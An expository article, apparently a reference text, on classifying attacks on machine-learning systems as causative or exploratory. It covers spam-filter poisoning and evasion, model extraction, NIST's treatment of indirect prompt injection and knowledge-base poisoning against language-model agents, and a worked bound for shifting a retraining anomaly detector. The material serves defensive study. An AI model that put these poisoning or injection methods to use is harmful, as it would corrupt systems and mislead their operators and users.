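# Classifying attacks on learning systems as causative or exploratory

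## What causative and exploratory attacks are

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data, so an attacker has two broad ways to make it fail. The attacker can change what the system learns, for instance by adding misleading examples to the data, or can leave the learning alone and look for inputs that the system already handles wrongly, sometimes by sending it queries and watching the answers. The first kind of attack is usually called causative and the second exploratory. These names come from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), in which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley called the distinction "influence".

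The Berkeley group had spam filters and network intrusion detectors in mind. Many such systems keep learning from the traffic they receive, so an attacker can change what they learn long after deployment. Most later taxonomies instead sort attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment. A defender choosing between the two schemes will want one that gives a clear answer for each attack, groups attacks that need the same defence, and helps the defender judge how long the damage will last and where to look for it. How well the Berkeley scheme does this depends on exactly what its definitions cover, which is less obvious than the two names suggest.

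### A spam filter and its two kinds of error

The Berkeley group's main test case was SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. Its training data is a collection of past messages that someone has sorted into spam and legitimate mail, called ham. The filter splits each message into tokens (mostly words) and gives each token a score, roughly the probability that a message containing it is spam. To classify a new message, it combines the scores of the message's tokens into one score. It labels the message "spam" if that score is above an upper threshold, "ham" if it is below a lower one, and "unsure" if it falls in between.

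The learner is the part of the system that turns data into lasting behaviour, together with what it has learned so far. In this filter, it consists of the scoring procedure and the current table of token scores. The classifier is the rule that takes a message and returns a label.

If we ignore the "unsure" label, the classifier can make two kinds of error. Security researchers call a malicious input "positive", so spam that the filter labels as ham is a false negative, and legitimate mail that it labels as spam is a false positive. A false negative lets an advertisement or a virus reach the user. A false positive may cause a shop to miss orders, and it is harder to notice because few people read their spam folders.

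### The definitions of 2006 and 2010

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), a longer journal article published four years after the first paper, restated the definitions. Both versions appear below, slightly condensed.

| | Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Barreno and colleagues, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Alters the training process through influence over the training data | Influences learning through control over training data |
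| Exploratory | Leaves the training process unaltered; uses probing, offline analysis or other techniques to discover information | Exploits misclassifications without affecting training |

The definition of exploratory attacks changed over time, while that of causative attacks hardly did. In the 2006 paper, an exploratory attacker seeks information about the learner. Evasion, meaning an input crafted so that a fixed model handles it wrongly, is included only because the paper also counts the search for undetected intrusions as exploratory. By 2010, exploratory attacks were defined as exploiting errors, and probing was one technique among others, since an attacker who knows enough about the algorithm and its data may find the weak spots without sending a query. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) then returned to wording close to that of 2006. That wording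 suits a category the paper added, the privacy violation, in which the harm is the attacker's extraction of confidential information from the learner.

So "exploratory" covers at least two activities, fooling a model and gathering information about it, neither of which changes the model.

A second inconsistency concerns the attacker's capability. The 2010 article explains the influence axis by whether the attacker is *able* to influence the training data. But it also notes that many spam filters train on all the mail available to them. Anyone who can send mail to such a filter has that ability, so on this wording every spammer would be a causative attacker. This is plainly not the intended meaning, because the article classes spammers' ordinary tricks (misspelling suspicious words, padding a message with innocent ones) as exploratory. An attack therefore has to be classified by what it does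 to the learner rather than by what the attacker could have done.

Influence is one of three axes. The second, security violation, separates integrity attacks, which get hostile inputs through as false negatives, from availability attacks, which make the system deny service, usually through false positives. The third, specificity, is a spectrum from targeted attacks on one particular input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs. Two choices on each axis give eight classes of attack.

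The 2010 article uses four spam-filter scenarios to show how influence combines with security violation. In "the spam foretold", a causative integrity attack, the spammer knows that the filter retrains on new mail and plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same nine distinct words, so a filter that considers only which words occur treats them the same. Once the filter has learned the harmless version as ham, the pitch gets through. The attack works only if the filter retrains on the harmless messages before the campaign begins, and it is less effective for words with a long history in spam, such as "Viagra".

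"The rogue filter" is the causative availability attack. Here the attacker sends messages that mix spam with the vocabulary of ordinary correspondence. The filter learns them as spam, the ordinary words pick up bad scores, and legitimate mail starts to disappear. (The group carried out attacks of this sort on SpamBayes.)

In the exploratory integrity attack, "the shifty spammer", the spammer leaves the token scores unchanged and rewrites the message until it gets through the filter, for example by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms. The garbled message may sell fewer watches, and the attack works better if the spammer can see which versions got through.

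The last scenario has two names in the article, "the unwanted reply" and "the mistaken identity". The attacker sends a spam campaign with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills with bounces, vacation notices and angry answers. This is a nuisance but hardly an attack on a learner, because the replies are not spam and a filter that lets them through has made no mistake. Barreno and colleagues acknowledge that exploratory availability attacks on learning components are uncommon. They suspect that someone who wants to deny service but cannot influence the learning will find easier ways to do it. They give some hypothetical examples, such as flooding a filter with pictures that take it a long time to process, but the exploratory attacks in their literature survey are mostly evasion and the probing that prepares for it.

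### The two games

The 2010 article also puts the distinction in formal terms, as two games between a defender and an attacker. The exploratory game goes like this:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure $H$, for example a support vector machine (a standard classification method) with particular settings.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure $A_E$ for shaping the evaluation data, the inputs on which the classifier will have to perform.
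3. A training set $X$ comes from a distribution $P_T$, over which the attacker has no control.
4. Training produces the classifier, $f = H(X)$.
5. The attacker's procedure sets the evaluation distribution, $P_E = A_E(X, f)$, and an evaluation set $E$ comes from it.
6. The players add up the cost, $\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C(x, f(x), y)$, where $x$ is an input, $f(x)$ the classifier's label for it and $y$ the true label.

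The causative game differs from the exploratory game only in that the attacker also chooses a procedure $A_T$ at step 2, which determines the training distribution at step 3, $P_T = A_T$. In both games, the cost depends on both $f$ and $E$. The attacker influences only $E$ in the exploratory game, but also influences $f$ in the causative game, because $f = H(X)$ and the attacker has tampered with $X$. This influence ranges from complete control over some fraction of the examples to a slight bias in how the data are generated.

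In the causative game, the attacker still has $A_E$. The spam foretold attack needs both procedures, one for the decoys and one for the campaign. The rogue filter attack does not need $A_E$, because the mail it blocks comes from people the attacker does not control. An attack with even one causative step is therefore classified as causative, however much probing and evasion it also involves.

Second, the two procedures have different information. $A_E$ takes $X$ and $f$ as arguments. The attacker may know them completely or in part, or may learn about $f$ by probing it with queries. $A_T$ has no arguments at this point, and the attacker commits to it before any classifier exists. Huang and colleagues note in a footnote that the game describes batch training, where the learner processes a whole data set at once, so an attacker gains nothing from an adaptive $A_T$ unless the data drift and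 the defender retrains.

### Why the influence axis was held to matter

According to Huang and colleagues, the influence axis determines the structure of the game and "the legal moves that each player can make". The other two axes determine only which errors the attacker wants, which shapes the cost function. A defender would therefore want to settle the influence axis first.

The two kinds of attack also require different measures of security, and a defender might be safe by one and vulnerable by the other. For causative attacks, the natural measure is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. The 2006 and 2010 papers both cite a theorem, published by Kearns and Li in 1993, that if the attacker controls a fraction $\beta \geq \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training examples, then in general no learner can guarantee an error rate of $\varepsilon$ or lower. To guarantee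 an error rate of 5%, for instance, the defender must keep the attacker's share below about 4.8%. The theorem doesn't apply to exploratory attacks, because they leave the training data untouched. For these, the relevant measure is the number of queries the attacker needs to find an input that the classifier gets wrong and that still serves the attacker's purpose. Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that for linear classifiers, under some restrictions, this number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

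Barreno (2008) argues in his doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, that causative attacks are in one sense more fundamentally attacks on learning than exploratory attacks are. Many kinds of system perform badly on cleverly modified inputs, but only a system that learns can be misled into forming a wrong model. He also notes that an exploratory attacker may exploit regularities particular to learned classifiers.

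The practical case rests on defences. Barreno and colleagues drew up a table in 2006 that assigns defences to classes of attack:

| Attack | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Regularization, randomization | Regularization, randomization |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Regularization | Regularization |
| Exploratory, targeted | Information hiding, randomization | Information hiding |
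| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Information hiding | None listed |

Regularization adds a penalty for complexity to the quantity that the learner minimizes in training. Instead of choosing the $f$ with the smallest total error on the training set, the learner chooses the one with the smallest value of

$$\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda J(f),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example, $J(f)$ grows with the complexity of $f$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily complexity counts. A learner under this constraint fits the individual examples less closely, and an attacker who supplies some of them gets less leverage. Information hiding means keeping secret whatever would help an attacker locate the classifier's mistakes, such as its training data or the features it uses. Randomization makes the exact position of the decision boundary, the line between what the classifier accepts and what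 it rejects, unpredictable. This hurts a targeted attacker most, because everything hangs on which side of the line one particular input falls.

The 2006 paper proposes a different way to detect each kind of attack. It suggests checking for causative attacks by testing the trained learner on a special set of known intrusions and variants of them. If the learner misses unusually many, somebody may have tampered with its training. The paper suggests catching clumsy exploratory attacks by watching the incoming data for a sudden cluster of inputs close to the decision boundary, which could be a sign of systematic probing.

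The authors call all this speculative, and the division is less clean than the table suggests. Secrecy also helps against causative attacks. In the dissertation's work on SpamBayes, for example, an attacker who wanted the filter to block one particular message was more successful when he could guess more of its words. According to the 2010 article, a learner that faces causative attacks must withstand both contaminated training data and everything an exploratory attacker might try, as one would expect from the asymmetry of the games.

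Still, some defences help against only one kind of attack and may even make the other easier. The 2010 article suggests that a complex space of possible classifiers makes it harder for an attacker to infer which one was learned, but notes that complexity has to be balanced with regularization. Regularization, which the 2006 table lists as a defence against causative attacks, can therefore make exploratory attacks easier. Conversely, in test-training, a defence against causative attacks in the 2010 article, the defender trains one classifier with a suspicious example and one without it, compares their accuracy, and discards the example if it lowers accuracy. This does nothing against an attacker who only wants to get one message past the existing filter.

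### Whether the axis depends on when an attack happens

Neither definition mentions deployment. The influence axis is appealing partly because it seems not to depend on when an attack happens, but the Berkeley papers contain evidence both for and against this independence.

The 2006 paper covers online learners, which update continuously as data arrive. It notes that this may make causative attacks simpler, because an adversary can help shape a prediction function that changes over time. Its example, an attack on an anomaly detector that retrains on traffic it has accepted, takes place entirely while the detector is in service. In the 2010 article, the classifier can alternate between training and evaluation, retraining on some or all of the old and new data. The article also includes a game of prediction with expert advice in which the defender updates in every round. The most explicit evidence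 is a diagram in Barreno's dissertation, which shows the evaluation set $E$ merging into the training set $X$ on retraining and the learner producing a new $f$. The same message can therefore be evaluation data at first and training data later.

However, both causative definitions contain the words "training data", which suggests to many readers a collection assembled before the system went live. In the one-shot games, training comes first and evaluation follows, with no return from step 6 to step 3. The article does allow for repeated play, but covers it in only one short paragraph. Barreno's introduction goes further and describes exploratory attacks by their timing, as ones that "take place post-training". The framework chapter of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the group's later textbook by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, opens with a section on the phases of learning.

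The conflict comes from the word "training", which can mean either the process that turns data into learned behaviour or the period before the system goes into use. The process may run at any time, including every night or after every message.

If "training" means a process rather than a stage, the causative/exploratory axis doesn't depend on when an attack occurs. An attack is causative if it works by supplying data to that process, whenever the process runs. Exploratory attacks can then also be called "post-training", because each comes after the training that produced the particular $f$ it exploits, even though later retraining may produce a different $f$.

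Reading "training" as a process rather than a period is the better interpretation of what the Berkeley group meant, although their wording doesn't require it. If training were a period, "causative" would just mean "before deployment", which conflicts with the group's own examples. In the "spam foretold" example, the decoys go to a filter that is already sorting people's mail. They arrive after the training period, so they would count as exploratory, but the 2010 article classifies them as causative. An online learner has no separate training period, so the period reading can't apply to it at all.

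A drawback of the process reading is that one cannot classify an attack by looking at the attacker alone. Suppose a spammer gets a disguised message past the filter on Monday. This is evasion, an exploratory attack. On Sunday the filter retrains using its own labels. The message enters the training set as ham and shifts the scores of its words towards ham, so similar messages will pass more easily. The spammer did nothing new between Monday and Sunday and may not know that the filter retrains. Huang and colleagues consider this feedback normal, because in most retraining the previous model selects or labels some of the data for the next one.

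The result is the opposite if the learner has some way of getting true labels for its training data, as the 2010 article assumes, for example from people who sort the messages by hand. The disguised message then enters the training set as spam, and the filter gets better at catching later messages like it. The same message can therefore be a pure evasion, accidental poisoning or useful training data for the defender, depending on how the system retrains. A defender needs to know how it retrains before applying the axis.

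### A notation for learners that change in use

The games have a symbol for the classifier and none for its history. The later cases need one, so the notation here extends the Berkeley group's; it is an addition made for this reference and does not appear in their papers. Let $s_t$ be the learned state at time $t$, meaning whatever the learner carries over from one input to later ones. In a spam filter this is the table of token scores, and in a neural network the weights. Let $x_t$ be the input, $o_t$ the output, and $d_t$ the new data that the learner takes up, if any. Then

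$$o_t = g(x_t, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = U(s_t, d_t).$$

In the first equation, which describes the system in use, the output depends on the input and the learned state. The second equation is the update rule, which computes the next state from the old state and the new data. The data $d_t$ may include $x_t$, the system's output, a user's verdict on that output, or information unrelated to $x_t$.

The idea of treating a learner this way is not new. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes the learner as a dynamical system, the kind of object that engineers steer with control theory. The model is the state, the attacker's data are the steering inputs, and the learning algorithm carries each state to the next. If the learner takes one step of gradient descent per example, the rule is

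$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, x_t, y_t),$$

where $w_t$ are the weights, $\eta_t$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction in which the error on the example $(x_t, y_t)$ grows fastest. Batch training is then a degenerate case with a single step. When Zhu turns to attacks at test time, he has to set the problem up differently. The thing the attacker steers is now the input, an image for example, and the model stays unmodified throughout. The split between causative and exploratory falls out of the mathematics here, although he does not use those terms.

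Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, apply the same kind of rule to learners that train on examples one at a time. Their attacker intercepts each example and may replace it before the learner receives it. Unlike the attacker who commits to $A_T$ in advance, this one knows the current model and can plan each replacement after seeing the effects of earlier ones, but it doesn't know future data. They suggest that this adaptivity may make online poisoning the more severe threat. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, apply the same form to the stored memory of AI agents instead of weights, with the new memory a function of the old memory and the record of the session just ended.

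In this notation, "training as a process" means running $U$. A batch learner runs it once on the whole training set, after which $s_{t+1} = s_t$. A filter that retrains weekly runs it once a week, and an online learner runs it at every step. To read training as a period is to assume that $U$ never runs after release, which is true of some systems but is not a property of attacks.

A causative attack works through $U$, and an exploratory attack works through $x_t$ and $g$ alone. Every input to an online learner changes its state, including failed attempts at evasion, so an attack should count as causative only if its harm depends on that change. Otherwise, no attack on such a learner would be exploratory. To apply this test, let $\tilde{s}_t$ be the state the learner would have had without the attacker's data, and compare $g(x_t, s_t)$ with $g(x_t, \tilde{s}_t)$. The shifty spammer's attack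 is exploratory because the message would have got past the untouched filter too. The watch pitch attack is causative because the message would have gone to the spam folder without the earlier decoys. An attacker may also combine the two methods, shifting the scores a little and disguising the message a little, with neither step sufficient alone. This attack is causative, in agreement with the games, because the untouched filter would have caught the message. A causative attack stays dangerous as long as $s_t$ differs from $\tilde{s}_t$ in a way that affects outputs, and deleting the offending message does not by itself undo the difference.

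## How later taxonomies replaced influence with lifecycle stage

Later authors often treated "training" as a stage in a system's lifecycle instead of a process that an attacker could influence. By 2020, many who had borrowed the Berkeley terms were using "causative" for attacks during training and "exploratory" for attacks after it. The change came through small rewordings, some of them by members of the Berkeley group.

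### From influence to stage

Huang and colleagues still had in mind learners that change in use. Their 2011 taxonomy covers attacks on "online" algorithms, including any that the operator retrains periodically, and they warned of mischief during "training (including periodic re-training)". One of their examples is an attack on Autograph, a system that wrote rules for blocking computer worms. Autograph first picked out machines that seemed infected because they were scanning the network, then inferred what to block from those machines' traffic. In the attack, devised by Chung and Mok, one machine scans the network to look infected and then sends packets that resemble legitimate traffic to some chosen resource, so Autograph learns to block the legitimate traffic too. Huang and colleagues class this as causative, although the attacker only sends traffic to a system in operation.

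Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) offered an early rewording in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. They kept the Berkeley definition, under which an exploratory attack does not influence the learning algorithm, and inferred that causative attacks may influence training data, or both training and testing data, while exploratory attacks affect only testing data. This wording emphasizes which data set an attack affects rather than what it does to the learner. The two data sets overlap in a system that retrains. A footnote counts data collected in operation for retraining as "training" data and data that the classifier labels in operation as "testing" data, so a single email can be both. Biggio, Fumera and Roli therefore still treated training as a process, but a reader who skips the footnote will probably picture the two fixed data sets of an ordinary machine-learning experiment.

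The book chapter *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, went further. It called an attack exploratory "if it targets the classification phase", and matched poisoning with the training phase and evasion with the deployment phase. Two of the co-authors, Nelson and Rubinstein, had also worked on the 2011 taxonomy, so the change was hardly due to unfamiliarity with it. The chapter's running example is a detector for malicious PDF files. Adding misleading files to the training set is a causative attack. Querying the finished detector to learn which attributes it relies on, then redesigning a malicious file to avoid them, is an exploratory attack. If the detector's owner trains it only once, classifying attacks by phase gives the same result as classifying them by influence.

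Several later authors kept the distinction between attack phases but said less about the learner. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, wrote that causative attacks affect the training data and exploratory attacks affect the model at test time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, organised their survey of attacks and defences by phase. They used "exploratory attacks" as another name for attacks at inference time, when a trained model produces outputs for new inputs.

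The change is complete in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), by Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt. Their taxonomy still has an axis called "attacker's influence", but its two values are the training stage and the "inference or testing stage". They write that an exploratory attacker "has influence" on the model during inference, whereas in the original scheme an exploratory attacker has no influence on the learner.

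*Security Matters* (2018), another survey, kept the older category and defines influence as control over the training process. One attack it counts as causative is a trojan attack in which the attacker retrains a finished model on extra data so that it responds to a trigger. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, allow a causative attacker to act during training "offline or online", and list retraining as a phase at which poisoning can happen. They also point out that the attacker's position differs between initial training and retraining. Developers usually keep the initial training set confidential and well protected, but a spam or malware filter that retrains on its daily inputs takes samples from untrusted sources. An attacker who waits for retraining can therefore submit poisoned samples easily, but usually knows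 little about the model. A taxonomy with only two stages does not separate this attacker from one who poisons the initial training set.

The rewording caused little trouble, most likely because most of the models in this literature had fixed weights. Papernot and colleagues describe the parameters as fixed once training completes, and Machado and colleagues surveyed attacks on image classifiers, which researchers typically train once on a standard dataset. In the notation introduced earlier, the update rule $U$ never runs after release, so the influence axis and the stage split classify nearly every attack the same way.

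Papernot and colleagues warned that an attacker can slowly alter an online learner "with crafted inputs submitted at runtime", but their division into training and inference has no separate category for this exception.

An attack can also belong to the training stage without being causative. The weakest attack on training that Papernot and colleagues list is reading the training data, which helps an attacker build a substitute model and test attacks on it. This attack is exploratory on the influence axis because it leaves the learner unchanged.

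### The narrowing of "exploratory"

The word "exploratory" changed in a second way. The Berkeley papers used it both for fooling a model and for gathering information about it, and attackers often do one after the other. Sethi and Kantardzic give the example of a website that distinguishes people from bots by their mouse movements. The attacker guesses that the delay before a click matters, submits clicks with delays from across the normal human range, and notes which the site accepts. The bot then uses one of the accepted delays. Sethi and Kantardzic treat the whole campaign as exploratory, but within that category they separate evasion, which an attacker with little information can attempt by imitating legitimate inputs, from reverse engineering, which uses probes to work out how the model classifies inputs.

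Other authors kept only half of the old meaning, but not always the same half, so two papers about "exploratory attacks" may have no attack in common. In their introduction, Papernot and colleagues reserve "exploratory" for attacks that induce a chosen output and call attempts to extract the model "oracle attacks", though later in the same paper "exploratory" covers both again. Machado and colleagues use "evasive" and "exploratory" as synonyms. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) instead lists causative, evasion and exploratory attacks as three separate classes, and uses "exploratory" for attempts to learn a model's parameters, its settings or its training data.

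Model extraction is worth separating from evasion because training a model to resist disguised inputs would do little to prevent extraction. The attacker queries the model and uses the answers to build a copy, which does harm without causing any misclassification. Extraction can also be cheap. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that nine cents' worth of queries, at Amazon's prices, was enough to extract most of the linear classifiers they tested. When the server randomly altered its answers at a constant rate, the cost rose about fortyfold to $3.65, which is still affordable.

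But the three-way list mixes two distinctions. Causative attacks differ from the other two classes in their effect on the learner, while evasion and extraction differ from each other only in the attacker's goal. The privacy category that Huang and colleagues added already captures this second difference, making evasion an exploratory integrity attack and extraction an exploratory privacy attack. Here "exploratory" keeps its broad meaning, and the narrower activities are called evasion and probing.

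### Where NIST draws the line

The stage split entered official vocabulary through a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). The draft sorted attack techniques into training, which covered data access and poisoning, and testing, which covered evasion and oracle attacks. It listed the survey by Papernot and colleagues among its five primary sources and the Berkeley papers among its additional ones. The Papernot survey's influence shows in the training techniques, which range from reading the data to corrupting the algorithm's logic, much as they do in the survey.

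NIST withdrew the draft in 2023 and replaced it with NIST AI 100-2. The latest edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), came out in March 2025. There appears to be no 2026 revision. NIST's publication page shows only minor correction notes from April and June 2025, and the OECD.AI Policy Navigator (2026), an international database of AI policies, still listed the March 2025 edition in May 2026.

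Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI. For predictive systems, training-time attacks are poisoning attacks, in which the attacker may control part of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. Deployment-time attacks target a model that is "already trained". They include evasion, privacy attacks and some availability attacks, such as energy-latency attacks, which use queries to make the model consume excessive time or power. Energy-latency attacks are real examples of the exploratory availability attack, for which Barreno and colleagues gave mostly hypothetical examples in 2010. Neither these definitions nor those for generative AI cover a model that keeps learning after deployment.

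For generative AI, the training stage consists of pre-training, often on text or images scraped from the web, and fine-tuning, which adapts the pre-trained model to particular uses. The other category is inference-time attacks. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these to the fact that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so that an attacker can hide instructions in what should be data. This gives inference time a wide scope:

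- **Retrieval.** In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as data taken in at runtime.
- **Indirect prompt injection.** A third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will later read. The victim is often the model's own user.
- **Agents.** An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions it selects, and feeds the results back to it. Vassilev and colleagues expect agents to suffer from prompt injection with worse consequences, because they can run code or send data out. Their short section on agents mentions memory only as a feature that some agents have.

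The term "poisoning" fits one entry awkwardly. In the part on predictive AI, poisoning attacks "occur during the ML training stage". The part on generative AI lists "knowledge base poisoning", in which the attacker corrupts the documents that a retrieval system draws on, under indirect prompt injection, which it classes as an inference-time attack. The word "poisoning" is natural here because a corrupted document stays in the database and can affect many later answers, but the model has already been trained and its weights do not change.

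The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities as well as by stage. Its two main diagrams arrange attacks by goal and capability and do not mark stage. The taxonomy lists six capabilities for predictive AI and four for generative AI. One of the six, "label limit", is a restriction rather than a capability, since it records whether the attacker can choose the labels of the poisoned examples. The table below lists the others, with a last column added for this reference.

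| Capability | Type of AI | What the attacker can do | Does using it change the learned state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Both | Insert or modify training examples | Yes |
| Model control | Both | Modify the model's parameters | Yes, directly |
| Source code control | Predictive | Modify the learning algorithm or its software libraries | Yes, if the change affects learning |
| Testing data control | Predictive | Modify inputs to the deployed model | Only if the system learns from its inputs |
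| Query access | Both | Submit inputs and see the outputs | Only if the system learns from its inputs |
| Resource control | Generative | Modify documents or web pages that the model will read | Only if the system keeps what it reads |

This list of capabilities keeps much of the influence axis. It improves on the Berkeley definitions in one respect, because it covers an attacker who edits a model's parameters and so changes the learner without touching any training data. It can also record several capabilities for one attacker. For example, someone who sends mail to a filter that retrains has both query access and some control over training data.

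An attack's lifecycle stage cannot show which of the attacker's capabilities did the damage. The same problem arose when the Berkeley group explained influence in terms of the attacker's ability in its 2010 article.

### The case for sorting by stage

The main advantage of sorting attacks by lifecycle stage is that it is easy. If nobody updates the weights after release, a defender only needs to know when the attacker acted. Classifying by influence can require comparing the learner with one the attacker did not affect, which for a large model would mean training it again.

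Classifying attacks by lifecycle stage also matches how organisations divide the work. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in generative AI, more than in predictive AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. For example, if a publisher distributes a training set as a list of web addresses, an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their contents. To guard against this, the publisher can release cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the original files, and whoever downloads the files can check them against the hashes. A company that later builds a chatbot on the finished model can do neither, but it can restrict which tools the chatbot may use and which outside documents it may read. A contract or security audit can therefore usefully distinguish attacks that happened before the company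 received the model from those that happened after.

Sethi and Kantardzic also argue from access. They suggest that developers can prevent causative attacks by curating the training data and protecting it with authentication and encryption. Exploratory attacks are harder to stop because they arrive through the same channel as customers' ordinary inputs. This argument is convincing for a model whose training set is kept in a secure database, but it fails for the filters that Xiong and colleagues describe, because their training data also come in through the customers' channel.

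Even for frozen models, the defence against an attack may belong to a different stage from the attack itself. A standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the developer adds disguised inputs to the training set long before the attack. In membership inference, an attacker queries a deployed model to find out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Differential privacy protects against this by limiting how much any one record can affect the result, and developers commonly apply it during training. For users' attempts to talk a chatbot out of its restrictions, Vassilev and colleagues list countermeasures in pre-training, post-training, evaluation and deployment. A defender can use the stage of an attack to identify who is in a position to observe it, but the people who can prevent it may work at a different stage.

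### Three questions for each case

These arguments are strongest for models that stop learning at release. The systems in the following cases often retain information from their inputs or do not clearly separate data from instructions, so it is less clear how well either scheme classifies attacks on them. We therefore ask the same three questions about each case, and use a classifier that its owner trains once and never updates to illustrate a good answer.

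1. **Does the scheme give one clear answer?** Two people who know how the system works and what the attacker did should put the attack in the same class. With the frozen classifier they will. A mislabelled training image is causative and training-time, and a doctored image sent to the finished model is exploratory and deployment-time.

2. **Does it group attacks that need the same defence?** A class is useful if a measure that works against one member tends to work against the others, and if members of the other class call for something else. Screening the training data helps against many kinds of poisoned image and does nothing about images doctored after release. Adversarial training is aimed at the doctored ones.

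3. **Does it tell a defender how long the damage lasts and where to look for it?** The poisoned image can cause errors for as long as the model stays in use, and the defender has to search the training set and the weights. The doctored image causes an error only when somebody submits it, and the place to look is the record of inputs.

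## Anomaly detectors that retrain on the traffic they accept

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something differs from it too much. Security engineers like them because they can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. But normal traffic changes over time, so the operator has to keep retraining the detector on recent traffic, and there is too much of it to check by hand. A common shortcut is to let the detector select its own training data, so that the next training set includes the traffic it accepted as normal and leaves out whatever it flagged.

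Retraining only on accepted traffic keeps obvious attacks out of the training set, but lets in anything an attacker can get the detector to accept. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes a virus detector that he and his Berkeley colleagues built to spot infected computers from their outgoing email. He admits that they never considered that someone might contaminate its training data. He then worked out how much effort such contamination would take, using a detector simple enough to analyse exactly.

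### Moving a sphere

Barreno and colleagues (2006) analysed a detector that treats each event, such as a network packet, as a point in space, with its measured features as coordinates. The detector's boundary is a hypersphere (a sphere in any number of dimensions) with a fixed radius $R$, centred at the mean of the training data. It accepts points inside the boundary as normal and flags those outside as anomalous. At each retraining, it adds the points it has accepted to its training set, never removing any, and moves the centre to the new mean. In the notation introduced earlier, the learned state $s_t$ is the centre and the number of training points, and the update rule $U$ recalculates the mean.

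The attacker wants to get one particular point past the detector, such as an intrusion packet that currently sets off the alarm. Let $D$ be the distance, in radii, from this target to the surface of the sphere, which is how far the centre has to move before the sphere reaches the target. Sending the target itself repeatedly achieves nothing, because the detector flags it and leaves it out of the training set. The attacker can instead send points, harmless in themselves, that lie on the edge of the sphere on the line from the centre to the target. The detector accepts these points, and no other acceptable point pulls the mean further towards the target. After the next retraining the sphere has moved a little towards the target, and the attacker can place more points on its new edge.

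Let $T$ be the number of retraining rounds, $M$ the total number of attack points, and $M_i$ the number sent by the end of round $i$. In the simplest version the detector has no earlier data, so a single point in the first round moves the centre by a full radius. In each later round, the attacker adds $M_i - M_{i-1}$ points at distance $R$ from the current centre, which moves the mean by $1 - M_{i-1}/M_i$ radii. The total displacement is

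$$D = 1 + \sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}\right) = T - \sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}.$$

The attacker faces a trade-off here. Sending many points in one round moves the centre further in that round, but those points then weigh the mean down and make it harder to move later. The best plan is to multiply the running total by the same factor in every round. Solving for $M$ gives a lower bound on the attacker's effort:

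$$M \geq \left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}.$$

Suppose the target is three radii outside the sphere, so $D = 3$. With four rounds the attacker needs $(3/1)^3 = 27$ points, sent in batches of 1, 2, 6 and 18. The first batch moves the centre by one radius and each of the others moves it by two thirds of a radius. With ten rounds the bound falls to $(9/7)^9$, or about 9.6 points, and as the number of rounds grows it approaches $e^{D-1} = e^2$, about 7.4. These figures allow fractions of a point. If only whole points are allowed, the attacker needs 11, and ten rounds are enough to place them. With three rounds, no number of points is enough, because every round after the first moves the centre by less than one radius.

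So an attacker who can wait for ten retrainings needs less than half as many points as one who has only four. Each retraining moves the edge of the sphere and therefore the furthest point the detector will accept. Huang and colleagues describe this more generally as a way to amplify a weak attack over many iterations.

A real detector starts with some honest data, which makes it harder to move. If it has $N$ honest points when the attack begins, the bound becomes

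$$M \geq N\left[\left(1 - \frac{D}{T}\right)^{-T} - 1\right] \geq N\left(e^{D} - 1\right).$$

The first expression applies to a fixed number of rounds and the second to any number. For a detector with 1,000 initial points, they give the following minimum numbers of attack points:

| Retraining rounds | $D = 1$ | $D = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,160 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 1,868 | 8,313 |
| 52 | 1,745 | 6,687 |
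| No limit | 1,718 | 6,389 |

A patient attacker again needs far fewer points, especially for the more distant target. But even the most patient attacker has to send more points than the detector started with, and the number needed grows exponentially with distance. Nelson considered this result encouraging for defenders.

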